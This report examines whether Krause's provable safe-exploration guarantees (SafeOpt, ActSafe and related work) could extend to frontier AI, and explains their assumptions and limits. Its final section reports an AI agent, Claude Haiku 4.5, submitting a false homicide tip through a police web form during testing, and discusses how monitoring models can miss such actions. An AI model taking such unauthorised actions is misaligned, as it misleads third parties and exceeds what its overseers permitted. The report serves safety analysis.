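# Andreas Krause on Whether Provable Guarantees Can Reach Frontier AI

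## What Krause has said about reliable AI and guarantees

Andreas Krause is a professor of computer science at ETH Zurich, known for algorithms that learn by trial and error while provably avoiding unsafe actions. Such algorithms usually have one well-defined job, such as flying a drone. Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents that developers build on them. These systems have no single job, and whether provable guarantees can extend to them is an open question. Krause appears never to have answered it directly in public, and his silence is not evidence of his view either way. He has spoken about related questions, such as how reliable AI should be and which of its risks deserve attention.

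A provable guarantee is a mathematical statement that a system stays within a limit, always or with a stated probability, if listed assumptions hold. For a machine that takes one action after another, it often has this form:

If *A* holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ, *g*(*a*ₜ) ≥ *h* at every step *t*.

Here *A* is the list of assumptions, *a*ₜ is the action at step *t*, *g* measures how safe an action is, *h* is the lowest acceptable value, and δ is a small failure probability that the engineer picks. For a drone, *g* might be the distance to the nearest wall, and *h* might be half a metre.

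The guarantee holds only if its assumptions fit the real drone. Suppose δ is 1 percent, but the engineer is only 80 percent confident that they do. She can then count on safety with a probability of about 79 percent (0.80 × 0.99). In a laboratory, she can raise her confidence by measuring the drone and the air around it. With frontier AI, the difficulty starts before anyone attempts a proof, because there is far less to measure. A language model with access to email and the web acts in settings that nobody has fully described, among people who react to what it does. Even *g* is unclear, since no instrument measures the harm in a paragraph of advice.

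### Career and interests

Krause took his master's degree in Munich in 2004 and wrote his doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University on optimal information gathering, the problem of deciding which data are worth collecting. He joined ETH Zurich in 2011 after a period at Caltech. *Mastermind of active machine learning*, the ETH Board's profile of him for his 2021 Rössler Prize, helps explain why the subject led him to guarantees. A learner that chooses its own experiments must balance using what already works against trying something new, and each choice also affects which data it will have later. The ETH Board credits Krause with the first mathematical method that provably handles this dilemma in complex applications, under certain assumptions. The method is a form of Bayesian optimisation, in which the algorithm keeps a statistical model of an unknown function, with error bars, and uses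 it to pick the next experiment.

Falling Walls' *Andreas Krause*, a jury profile from 2022, lists him as founding chairman of the ETH AI Center and co-founder of LatticeFlow, an ETH spin-off. He later served on the United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on AI. LatticeFlow sells AI assurance, meaning tests and documentation that a company can use to show that its AI system meets a requirement. As a co-founder, Krause has an interest in demand for that kind of evidence, which is relevant when the firm hosts the discussion.

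### Guarantees in his talk abstracts

In reinforcement learning, developers train a system to choose actions by rewarding good outcomes. The system usually learns that an action is bad by trying it, which is harmless in a video game but can crash a drone. Safe exploration means learning from new actions without ever taking one that breaks a safety limit. Krause used a drone as an example when he explained the idea to the ETH Board. At first, nobody knows exactly what will make the drone crash, so it has to behave cautiously. As it collects and analyses data, it can fly better without endangering itself or anyone else.

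In abstracts for talks on this work since 2018, Krause writes that his methods are guaranteed to be safe "under some regularity conditions". Roughly, the unknown functions must be smooth enough that a value at one point helps predict the values nearby. A mathematician will read the phrase as the main caveat, but a lay listener could easily take it for a formality. The ETH Board's profile similarly mentions "certain formal safety guarantees under specific conditions", though that wording is the profile writer's, not Krause's.

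The claim in the abstracts applies to a learner that runs experiments and observes, with some noise, how close each one came to the limit. It does not automatically extend to a model that learned from text and then acts on instructions from strangers. Extending it would first require a measurable limit for such a model and a reason to believe the smoothness assumption holds.

### The 2021 interview

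In the ETH Board's *Trustworthy AI requires interdisciplinary collaboration*, an interview from the time of the Rössler Prize, Krause said he wanted AI to be "as reliable and manageable as conventional software systems". That standard doesn't require proof, because engineers rely on testing and repair for most software and have machine-checked proofs for only a few programs, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel. Krause described much the same process for learning systems: study the mistakes, understand their cause, and adapt the algorithm so that they don't recur. Safe exploration is for cases where even the first mistake must be avoided, such as when it would wreck a drone.

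Krause's most consequential remark for frontier AI was that "one can only assess the trustworthiness of AI in context of specific applications". Requirements differ too much between applications for a general verdict. Self-driving cars and medical decision systems need much higher levels of safety than film recommenders because their mistakes can do far more damage. The problems of medicine also do not translate directly into those of law or insurance.

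He was also concerned about unexpected behaviour. A sticker on a road sign is sometimes enough to defeat an image recognition system, although it would not mislead a human driver. A developer who tests only clean signs would miss the fault. A good average score is therefore not a guarantee, because the system can still fail on inputs that the tests did not cover.

Krause did not think it mandatory to understand precisely how a system reached a decision, since nobody knows which neurobiological factors drive a human decision either. People can still explain their decisions, and he wanted learning systems to acquire a similar ability. In the road sign example, a developer could then check whether the model had relied on the background instead of the sign. But people are often wrong about their own motives, and a model that imitates human explanation could be wrong in the same way.

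This view fits the guarantees he works on. Bounding the effects of a system's actions does not require explaining why the system chose them, so on Krause's terms the opacity of large models would not by itself rule out a guarantee. But opacity would remove one way of justifying the guarantee's assumptions. An engineer who cannot inspect a model's reasoning needs other grounds for believing that it will keep behaving as it did in tests.

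Krause added that an ethical question cannot have a purely technical answer, and that a computer scientist cannot decide alone what makes a system's decisions fair. Similarly, a proof can establish that a system respects the limit *h* in a guarantee, but people have to choose that limit, and they may choose badly.

Krause gave the interview before ChatGPT, and part of it is now dated. He described generalising knowledge across domains and quickly grasping very different problems as a uniquely human ability, and said that AI was "very far away" from it. A single general-purpose model can now write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts. His rule about specific applications therefore comes from a time when a typical AI system had only one application.

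### The 2023 interview on a pause

Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported on 29 March 2023 that technologists had called for a six-month halt to the creation of AI more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Krause responded in *A development freeze would jeopardise transparency*, an ETH News interview with him and Alexander Ilic, the executive director of the ETH AI Center. Ilic, not Krause, made the remarks there about testing and certification.

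Krause doubted that anyone could enforce a pause, given the commercial and strategic interests behind the models. He also found it hard to say what a pause should restrict without distorting competition or hampering useful applications. Developers could also carry on in secret. Work that had been largely open would then be hidden, and outsiders would find it almost impossible to learn which data had gone into a model and what flaws came with that data. He already saw signs of this.

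The last point matters for guarantees, because nobody can check assumptions about a system without access to it. It is weaker as an argument against a pause, because competition also produces secrecy. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that same month without describing its training data, and no moratorium was in force.

Instead of a pause, Krause called for fundamental research towards a safer and more trustworthy generation of AI, together with interdisciplinary work on its uses. He did not say which research he meant. Provable methods would fit the description, but so would many others. He was speaking as chair of a center that does this kind of research, so his advice is unsurprising, though that does not make it wrong.

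Krause regarded misinformation as a real danger because generative models were producing ever more realistic text and images. It annoyed him that the public debate did not separate such risks from "science fiction – our world being taken over by machines". He had made a similar point in 2021, when he told the ETH Board that he was more concerned about people using current technology blindly or abusing it.

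The kind of guarantee people would ask for depends partly on which dangers they take seriously. A low failure rate is useful against misinformation. But a low average rate offers little comfort against a very capable system that looks for gaps in its constraints, because the system may steer towards the rare cases where they fail. Krause did not draw this connection himself, but his 2023 remarks give no reason to think he had in mind the stronger guarantee that such a system would require.

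In September 2026 the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, called for better control across the industry and slower development of powerful models, and the heads of other AI companies agreed. Nine researchers, not including Krause, responded to the proposal for Science Media Center Germany in *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* ("Is slower AI research needed?") (Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues, 2026). They favoured regulation and evaluation and considered the risks real but hard to measure. Krause's objection based on commercial interests is somewhat weaker now that the companies themselves are asking for a slowdown, but his worry about covert training still applies. It is not known whether he would still speak of science fiction.

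### Davos, the United Nations and a textbook

Organisers of Krause's more recent appearances named him in their summaries but did not report what he said. Swisscom lists him and Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, at a breakfast on UN AI governance in Davos on 16 January 2024. The advisory body on which Krause served published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, that September. Its recommendations included an international scientific panel on AI and an exchange for AI standards. These proposals concern institutions and represent the body as a whole, so they do not show Krause's own opinion of mathematical guarantees.

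LatticeFlow AI hosted several sessions in Davos. The company lists Krause among the participants in a roundtable on safety audits and standards. He moderated another roundtable in 2025, which LatticeFlow AI's *Bridging the Gap in the EU AI Act* describes as a discussion of how companies can meet "use case-specific requirements" along with industry standards and regulation. That wording is the company's, though it is close to Krause's 2021 position.

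He moderated again on 20 January 2026. According to LatticeFlow AI's *AI House Davos 2026*, the topic was trust by evidence: reproducible evaluations, records that auditors can inspect, and continuous checks on how AI agents behave. Yoshua Bengio, who sat on both panels, co-authored the 2024 proposal for Guaranteed Safe AI, a family of approaches that aim at quantitative safety guarantees. The company's account includes no comment from Krause on that proposal.

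Evidence of this kind is different from a provable guarantee, although it too can bound a system's failure rate. If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, a statistician can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1 percent (roughly 3 divided by the number of tests). The calculation assumes that future cases resemble the tests. That assumption fails when users look for prompts that break the system or when an agent moves into a new environment.

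Krause was a panelist in another session at Davos in 2026, on collective systems for AI safety. RegHorizon (2026), whose managing partner led the session, reports that it covered certification, audits and technical benchmarks. According to RegHorizon's summary, the panel concluded that "no single lever" would suffice and that safety needs research, industrial evidence and international standards together. The summary does not attribute this conclusion to Krause, though he may well agree with it.

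His own recent writing is more mathematical. In *Probabilistic Artificial Intelligence*, his 2025 textbook with Jonas Hübotter, the part on reinforcement learning closes with methods that use uncertainty to guide exploration while reasoning about safety. This confirms his continued interest in the approach, but it is not a forecast about frontier AI.

### What a guarantee for a general-purpose model would cover

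If reliability belongs to an application, as Krause held in 2021, it isn't obvious what a guarantee for a general-purpose model would cover. One option is to prove a property that holds in every use of the model, but it is hard to find one that is both precise and useful. "The model never outputs this exact string" is precise, but a user can get around it with a paraphrase. "The model never helps anyone do harm" would be very useful, but nobody knows how to write it as a formula.

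The alternative is a separate guarantee for each application. This follows Krause's rule, but the failure probabilities add up. If a provider has 1,000 applications, each with a guarantee that fails with probability at most 0.1 percent, the standard bound on the chance that at least one fails is the sum, 100 percent, which rules nothing out. To keep the total at 1 percent, the provider would need 0.001 percent for each. The sum also covers only the applications that someone has listed, and people value a general-purpose model largely because they can use it for others.

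A guarantee could also apply to the system around the model. For example, a hospital might let a language model draft replies to patients while a small, separate program blocks any message that changes a prescription. Engineers could state this limit exactly and perhaps prove that it holds, provided the program recognises every such change, however it is worded. They would still have to test whether the rest of the reply is sound medical advice.

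## What the safe-exploration theorems prove and what they assume

The guarantees in Krause's papers apply to a simpler situation than a language model in a hospital. A learner tries one setting at a time, measures how safe it was, and uses the result to choose the next one. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos et al., 2015), which Krause co-authored, introduced the basic algorithm, SafeOpt. Much of his later work on safe exploration builds on it.

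### How SafeOpt works

One application Sui and colleagues had in mind was therapy for spinal cord injuries. Implanted electrodes stimulate the spinal cord, and some patterns help the muscles recover while others cause pain. A therapist wants to find a good pattern without trying a painful one.

Let *x* be a setting, such as a choice of electrodes, and let *f*(*x*) be its true value, which nobody knows in advance. A setting is safe if *f*(*x*) ≥ *h*, where *h* is again the lowest acceptable value. In the original algorithm, *f* measures both benefit and safety. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended the algorithm to handle several separate safety functions, so that an engineer could, for example, improve a drone's speed while limiting its tilt.

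SafeOpt works as follows:

1. It starts from a safe seed, which is a set of one or more settings that people already know to be safe.
2. It fits a Gaussian process to the measurements so far. This statistical model gives a prediction μ(*x*) and an error bar σ(*x*) for every setting. The error bar is small near settings that the learner has measured and larger further away.
3. It computes a lower confidence bound, μ(*x*) − βσ(*x*). The number β determines how many error bars to subtract.
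4. It adds a new setting *x′* to the safe set if some setting *x* already in the set satisfies μ(*x*) − βσ(*x*) − *L* · *d*(*x*, *x′*) ≥ *h*. Here *d* is the distance between the two settings, and *L*, the Lipschitz constant, limits how steeply *f* can change.
5. Within the safe set, it considers the settings that might be the best and those that might help to enlarge the set. It tries the one with the most uncertain value and returns to step 2.

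A simpler algorithm would always try the most promising safe setting. Krause notes in his 2021 talk slides, *Safe and Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, that this approach gets stuck. Trying a mediocre setting at the edge of the safe set may be the only way to learn that better ones lie beyond it, but the simpler algorithm skips that setting in favor of more promising ones.

### A worked example

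Suppose *h* = 0 and the model predicts μ = 0.8 with an error bar of σ = 0.1 at a setting in the safe set. With β = 2, the lower bound is 0.8 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.6. If *L* = 2, the value can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so it cannot drop below 0 within a distance of 0.6 / 2 = 0.3. SafeOpt counts every setting within that distance as safe.

Suppose the engineer was wrong about *L* and its true value is 4. At a distance of 0.3, *f* could fall by 1.2, to −0.6. SafeOpt would still treat that setting as safe, and the engineer might discover the mistake only when the learner tried it.

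A mistake about β has a similar effect. If β should have been 5, the lower bound is only 0.3 and the safe distance is 0.15, half of what the algorithm assumed. The engineer could choose a very large β to be safe, but at β = 8 the lower bound is 0 and the learner cannot move at all.

### What the theorem states

Sui and colleagues proved that, if their assumptions hold, two things are true together with probability at least 1 − δ:

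- *f*(*x*ₜ) ≥ *h* at every step *t*, so the learner never tries an unsafe setting.
- After a finite number of steps, the algorithm identifies a setting whose value is within ε of the best one it could safely reach.

The failure probability δ covers the whole run, however long it lasts.

The guarantee covers only therapies that SafeOpt can safely reach. If a band of painful patterns separates the best therapy from the seed, SafeOpt will never find that therapy, because it would have to cross the band. The search can also be slow. The number of steps in the theorem grows with the size of the reachable set, and halving ε multiplies that number by at least four.

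The theorem also prescribes a very cautious value for β. Sui and colleagues multiply the error bar by √β, where β = 2*B* + 300γ log³(*t*/δ). *B* limits the complexity of *f*, and γ measures how much *t* observations could reveal about it. Even if γ is 1, ten steps at δ = 1 percent give a multiplier of more than 300. In the worked example, a multiplier of 8 was enough to stop the learner.

### Sequences of actions

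SafeOpt assumes each trial starts fresh, but a robot's actions change where it is and what it can do next. For example, a rover could drive safely into a crater and then be unable to climb out because the walls are too steep.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) addressed this problem in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* with an algorithm called SafeMDP. A Markov decision process describes a system by its states, the actions available in each state, and the state that follows each action. SafeMDP visits a new state only if its safety value is above the threshold and the learner can both reach it and return from it through safe states. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner explores everything it can safely reach, to within a tolerance ε, without entering an unsafe state.

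This result requires a finite number of states and exact knowledge of where each action leads. In the simulation, which used elevation data from Mars, the algorithm was given that driving north would move the rover one cell north, but not how steep the ground was.

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) allows the effects of actions to be partly unknown. The engineer supplies a rough physical model, and a Gaussian process learns that model's errors. Safety here means the system can always return to a target state, such as a car driving at a reasonable speed in the middle of its lane.

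To prove this, they used a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number, like the height of a marble in a bowl. The number is zero at the target. If every step from a state below a certain threshold lowers the number, the system stays below that threshold and eventually settles at the target.

The learner cannot be sure where an action will lead, so it checks the worst plausible outcome. Suppose the current height is 1 and the model predicts a height of 0.7 after the next step, give or take 0.2. The worst plausible height is 0.9, so the step goes downhill. A computer can check only a finite grid of states, so the method adds a margin to cover the states in between. With a margin of 0.05, the step passes because 0.9 is below 0.95. A coarser grid might need a margin of 0.15, and the step would fail because 0.9 is above 0.85.

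The controller can be a neural network, as long as someone can limit how sharply its output changes with its input. In a simulation by Berkenkamp and colleagues, a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons learned to balance a pendulum without ever letting it fall. For frontier AI, the harder requirement is a reliable model, with error bars, of the world in which the network acts. A pendulum is easier to model because two numbers, its angle and the angle's rate of change, describe its state.

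### The assumptions one by one

Sui and colleagues call the task "hopeless" without any assumptions about *f*. The theorems rely on the following:

- Someone knows a safe seed before learning begins. For SafeOpt this is at least one safe setting, and for the pendulum it is a controller that already works near the upright position. If the seed is unsafe, the first trial may do the damage.
- The unknown function is smooth, and the engineer knows a bound on how smooth. SafeOpt needs a value for *L* and a value for *B*, and neither may be too low. Knowing that the function is smooth in some general sense is not enough.
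- The measurement noise is well behaved. Errors must average out to zero, and very large ones must be impossible or extremely rare. A sensor that always reads too high would make dangerous settings look safe. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) extends the approach to more general noise, though it still needs a safe seed.
- The learner receives a safety measurement after each trial, before it relies on that trial to go further. If a therapy causes harm that appears only months later, the measurements will not reflect it in time.
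- The environment stays the same. SafeOpt keeps the tightest bounds it has ever computed, so its safe set can grow but never shrink. If a drone's motor wears out, settings that were safe last month remain on the list.
- People have specified the right constraint. If *f* measures only distance from walls, the theorem does not cover a drone that flies into a person.

SafeOpt cannot verify all of its assumptions from its own data. A few measurements may show that the noise is larger than expected, but they cannot rule out a sudden drop in *f* between two measured points. The engineer has to rule that out from what she knows about the machine.

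### Why the cost grows with dimension

SafeOpt checks settings on a finite grid. With ten grid points for each adjustable number, two numbers give 100 settings and twenty give 10²⁰. At a million settings per second, checking the larger grid once would take about three million years. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, consider the method impractical for more than about three adjustable numbers.

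Krause acknowledged the problem in his 2021 slides and presented LineBO as an answer. LineBO searches along one line at a time, so each search has only one dimension. His group used it to tune 24 parameters of a particle accelerator.

Avoiding the grid saves computation, but the learner still needs data. In the worked example, one measurement showed that settings within 0.3 of the measured one were safe. A circle of that radius covers about 28 percent of a square with sides of length 1, but a ball of that radius covers less than a trillionth of a twenty-dimensional cube with sides of the same length. Large language models have billions of parameters, so this kind of exploration could not cover their parameter space. It might still be useful for a handful of settings that control how a model operates.

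### The objection that practice departs from the theorem

Fiedler and colleagues mainly object that people don't run the algorithm in the theorem. The prescribed β is often too large to use, so implementations replace it with a constant, usually 2, 3 or 4. The guarantee doesn't cover such shortcuts, and as far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every implementation before theirs used one.

Krause's own papers are among their examples. Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2 in the rover simulation and explained that they were aiming for safety at each step, not jointly over the whole run. That is a much weaker aim. If each of 500 steps carries an independent 0.1 percent risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 39 percent. Berkenkamp and colleagues also used β = 2 for the pendulum and noted that their check then held for each state separately.

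To measure the effect, Fiedler and colleagues ran several versions of the algorithm on 100 artificial functions, 10,000 times each. Because they knew the true functions, they could count every unsafe trial. Their first remedy was to keep SafeOpt but compute β from a newer, tighter formula, in which β is the norm of *f* plus a term for noise. The norm is larger for functions that vary more sharply than the Gaussian process predicts. Every test function had a norm of 10, so the sound value of β was above 10, more than five times the usual constant.

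| Version | Runs that could not start exploring | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt with β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% |
| Newer formula, norm set too low (2.5) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% |
| Newer formula, correct norm (10) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% |
| Newer formula, norm set too high (20) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% |

The worst function is more informative here than the average because the theorem's limit of δ applies to every function that meets the assumptions. In the tests of the newer formula, δ was 1 percent. With the norm set too low, the average failure rate was still under 1 percent, but the rate for one function was more than 13 percent. An engineer has only one machine and cannot tell in advance whether it resembles the average or the worst case.

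With the correct norm, no run was unsafe, but almost a third could not start exploring. In practice, the engineer would not know the correct norm either. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that nobody can currently derive a reliable bound on it from ordinary engineering knowledge. They conclude that engineers cannot ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as safety depends on such a bound.

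Their preferred remedy is LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation), which leaves the Gaussian process out of the safety check. If the learner measures *y* at a setting *x*, and the noise can never exceed *E*, then *f*(*x*) is at least *y* − *E*. A new setting *x′* is safe if *y* − *E* − *L* · *d*(*x*, *x′*) ≥ *h*. With *y* = 0.8, *E* = 0.2, *L* = 2 and *h* = 0, the safe distance is again 0.3. If *L* and *E* are correct, this guarantee holds with certainty, so it needs no δ. The Gaussian process only helps choose among safe settings, so the engineer can adjust β freely.

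LoSBO also found slightly better settings than the other versions. But it has no proof of full exploration, and it still depends on *L*. If the true *L* is 4, the value at a distance of 0.3 could again be −0.6. In the tests, Fiedler and colleagues calculated *L* from the true functions and added 10 percent. The absence of failures is therefore consistent with the proof, but it doesn't show that an engineer could find *L* for a real machine. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers often can, from physics or detailed simulations. That is plausible for a motor, but no comparable physics limits how much the effect of a language model's answer changes when a user rewords the question.

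### Later replies

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, agree that assuming a known bound on the norm is "highly unrealistic", but they estimate the bound instead of abandoning it. Their algorithm generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far and uses a value near the top of the range of their norms as the estimate. They prove that, with confidence 1 − κ, the whole run is safe with probability at least (1 − γ)(1 − δ). Here γ is the allowed probability that the estimate is too low, and κ allows for an unlucky sample of random functions.

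The proof assumes that the true function's norm behaves like another draw from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. The engineer designs the distribution of those functions, including the range of their coefficients. She no longer has to guess the norm directly, but a poor design could still lead her to underestimate it.

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) offers another way to construct the bounds. It also requires a safe seed, and its guarantee applies to each step separately, so the risk can accumulate over a long run.

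Practice has changed less than theory. Most practical applications still set β to a constant such as 2 or 3, according to the September 2026 review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*. The reviewers accept that this often invalidates the guarantees, but think it can still produce usefully "cautious" behaviour. Without the guarantees, the main reason to trust such a system is its performance in tests.

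## How the assumptions fare in experiments and in language-model agents

The first test of SafeOpt on a real robot went well. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause used a modified version to tune the controller of a small commercial drone. They adjusted two numbers that set how strongly the drone reacts to its distance from a target and to its own speed. In each trial the drone had five seconds to move one metre, while overhead cameras tracked it and the algorithm scored the flight.

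The grid had 10,000 combinations, including some that would certainly cause a crash. After 30 trials the algorithm had found a fast, smooth controller, and no trial had scored below the safety threshold. An ordinary Bayesian optimisation algorithm would have started with a setting that makes the drone unstable.

A drone in a laboratory suits the theorem's assumptions. The engineers had a safe seed, a controller that flew poorly but stably. Cameras gave them a measurement within seconds, and conditions in the room stayed much the same. But the theorem did not cover the experiment. Berkenkamp and colleagues left out the Lipschitz constant, which they regarded as one more number to tune, and set β to 2. They also relied on unstable drones usually scoring badly, rather than measuring stability directly. And 30 successes are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as about 10 percent, which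 is 3 divided by the number of tests, as before.

### From two settings to a neural network

The drone's controller is a simple example of a policy, the rule that picks an action in each situation. Yarden As, Bhavya Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, tried to extend safe exploration to policies that are neural networks. Krause is a co-author. Their algorithm learns how the system responds to actions, and uses that model to judge a policy before running it:

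1. It starts with policies that people already know to be safe, runs one, and records what happens.
2. It fits a model that predicts the system's next state, with error bars. Every description of the system that stays within the error bars counts as plausible.
3. It estimates how much cost a new policy would incur under the worst plausible description. Cost measures unsafe behaviour, such as collisions. The policy passes only if this estimate is within a budget *d*.
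4. Among the policies that pass, it runs the one that leads to the largest error bars, because those situations have the most to teach. It then returns to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of episodes, it stops exploring and looks for the passing policy with the highest reward.

Suppose the budget is 25 and the plausible descriptions put a policy's cost between 10 and 28. The policy fails because its cost could exceed the budget. If more data narrow the range to between 12 and 22, the policy passes, although nobody has run it. The range represents epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks as data arrive.

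Much like SafeOpt's theorem, ActSafe's assumes a safe seed, well-behaved noise and known limits on smoothness. If these assumptions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that ActSafe runs has an expected cost of at most *d*. This limits only the average. A policy that causes no collisions in half of its episodes and 50 in the other half has an expected cost of 25, so it would satisfy a limit of 25.

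The theorem also guarantees a nearly optimal policy among those that ActSafe can safely reach, but finding it may take a very large number of episodes. That number grows with at least the sixth power of an episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies it by at least 64. The algorithm in the theorem is also difficult to implement when states and actions vary continuously. Acknowledging this, As and colleagues tested two approximations.

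One approximation uses a Gaussian process. In simulation, a pendulum had to stay below a speed limit, and a cart with a pole on it had to stay near the centre of its track. ActSafe never broke these limits in ten episodes of exploration. Two other algorithms did: OPAX, which explores without regard to safety, and a version of ActSafe that used the model's best guess instead of the worst case. The comparison with the best-guess version is more informative because it isolates the effect of the error bars. ActSafe's caution left it with a lower reward than either. Even the Gaussian-process version departs from the theorem, because it takes the worst of several simulated runs as the worst case and could miss a rarer run that is worse.

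The other approximation is for larger problems. A simulated robot that saw only camera images had to complete tasks such as reaching a goal while avoiding hazards. Its policy had 750,000 parameters. On every task, ActSafe violated the safety limit much less than three existing algorithms (LAMBDA, BSRP-Lag and CPO), although LAMBDA earned slightly more reward. In three harder tasks, where the robot received little guidance towards the goal, ActSafe exceeded the limit only once. The limit was fairly loose, at an average cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode.

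These are good results, but the theorem does not cover them, for several reasons:

- There was no safe seed. The robot first collected data for 200,000 steps, about 4 percent of its training, during which violations did not count. A neural network with random initial weights has to learn something before anyone can expect it to be safe.
- The error bars came from disagreement among several neural networks. If all of them make the same mistake, they agree, and the error bar is small where it should be large.
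- The researchers chose how heavily to penalise uncertainty by trial and error, as one of the algorithm's ordinary settings.

An unpenalised warm-up is reasonable for a robot in a simulator or behind a fence. A developer could likewise let a language-model agent practise on copies of websites, but would then need evidence that its behaviour on the copies predicts its behaviour on the real sites. The ActSafe theorem does not provide that evidence.

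### Error bars for language models

Krause has also worked on uncertainty in language models. In *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (2024), Jonas Hübotter, Krause and colleagues introduced SIFT, an algorithm that selects texts related to each prompt from a large collection. The model trains briefly on these texts before responding.

The usual way to select texts is to take those most similar to the prompt, but this can select near-duplicates that add little information. Suppose a user asks about the tax consequences of a divorce, and 64 percent of the initial uncertainty (measured as variance) concerns tax and 36 percent concerns divorce. The two most similar texts might both be about tax. If the first removes 91 percent of the uncertainty about tax and a near-copy raises that only to 95 percent, the pair leaves 39 percent of the total uncertainty. SIFT would instead choose one text on each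 subject, which would leave 9 percent if the divorce text also removed 91 percent of the uncertainty about divorce.

To estimate uncertainty, SIFT represents each text as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that related texts have similar lists. It then uses the same formula as a Gaussian process:

σ²(*x*) = *k*(*x*, *x*) − **k**ᵀ(**K** + λ**I**)⁻¹**k**

Here *x* is the prompt, *k*(*x*, *x*) is the initial uncertainty about it, and the remaining term is the uncertainty that the selected texts remove. The vector **k** lists the similarity of each selected text to the prompt, the matrix **K** lists the similarities among the selected texts, **I** is the identity matrix, and λ allows for noise. Because **K** includes the overlap between texts, adding a near-duplicate of a text already selected removes little further uncertainty.

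The proofs concern a simplified language model whose scores for the next word are a linear function of a fixed embedding. In that model, the gap between the predicted and the ideal word probabilities is at most βσ(*x*), with probability at least 1 − δ. The uncertainty also provably falls towards the lowest level that the collection of texts allows. A real language model is not linear, and training can change its embeddings too, so the bound is not guaranteed to hold for it.

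In experiments on the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, selecting data with SIFT consistently gave better text predictions than the usual selection method. The uncertainty estimate also helped to forecast how much a prompt would benefit from extra training, so the system could use more computation where it would help. This is evidence that the estimate is informative even for models that the theorem does not cover.

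However, lower uncertainty about a prediction does not guarantee safety. If someone asks how to make a poison, training on relevant chemistry texts will reduce the uncertainty, and the answer may become more dangerous as it becomes more accurate. SafeOpt puts error bars on a measured safety value, whereas SIFT puts them on the next word. SIFT's formula uses only the similarities between texts, not the content of the answer, so a safety guarantee would need a separate measure of harm.

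### A safety budget for generated text

Researchers outside Krause's group have tried to add such a measure. In *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) treat each new piece of text as an action under a constraint. Unsafe text uses up a safety budget, and the system tracks how much remains. If a response has used 8 units of a budget of 10, a continuation that would use 3 more is unacceptable, but one that would use 1 is allowed. The method works on the model's internal representations during generation and leaves its weights unchanged.

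Ji and colleagues define "almost surely" as "with a probability approaching one". This limit is stronger than ActSafe's, because a harmless response cannot compensate for a harmful one. But the formal guarantee depends on solving the decision problem, and a working program can examine only some of the possible continuations. The proof therefore does not establish how well their practical version, InferenceGuard, performs. In their experiments, InferenceGuard balanced safety and usefulness better than existing methods that also act during generation.

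The guarantee also depends on the cost. For open-ended text, developers usually get this score from another model trained on human judgements of harm. "Almost surely safe" then means almost surely within the budget according to that model. If the model gives a low cost to fraud instructions disguised as a short story, the guarantee permits them. A score for the text also does not measure what happens after an agent sends it.

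### Testing the assumptions on an agent that uses the web

Krause does not appear to have compared the assumptions of safe exploration with the conditions a language-model agent works in, so the comparison here is this report's own. The example is an agent that opens web pages, fills in forms and sends messages.

An incident involving Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 shows how hard it can be to obtain a safety measurement. On 18 July 2026, the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips to the Philadelphia police. Claude wrote that it might have information about the case and submitted the form. The false tip landed in the site's spam records and never reached investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic disclosed this incident and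 several others in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), and judged that the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact".

Claude was not running a safe-exploration algorithm, so the incident does not refute any theorem, but it does show what information such an algorithm would have received and how late. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip only on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police in early October. An agent that completes one task a minute would finish more than 100,000 tasks in those 72 days.

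The website accepted the form and nobody complained, so a learner that counted the absence of complaints as a good score would have wrongly added the action to its safe set and tried similar ones.

Anthropic's instructions also lacked the right constraint. They forbade Claude to buy anything, sign in or register on a site, give out personal details, or send destructive content. Bot Mutiny quotes the company as saying that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". A rule against form submissions would also block harmless searches and bookings. A rule against false statements to the police would be closer to what people want, but much harder for a program to check. ActSafe has the same difficulty, because it assumes that the cost of each action in each situation is already known.

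A second model can provide a faster measurement by judging each action before it takes effect. This helps, but it makes it harder to assume that errors average out to zero. A monitoring model that accepts one plausible lie will probably accept the next, and repeating the measurement does not remove that kind of error. People can audit a sample of the monitor's judgements to estimate how often it is wrong. Anthropic built tools that blocked all the cases in its report, which is encouraging, but the company already knew those cases when it ran the test.

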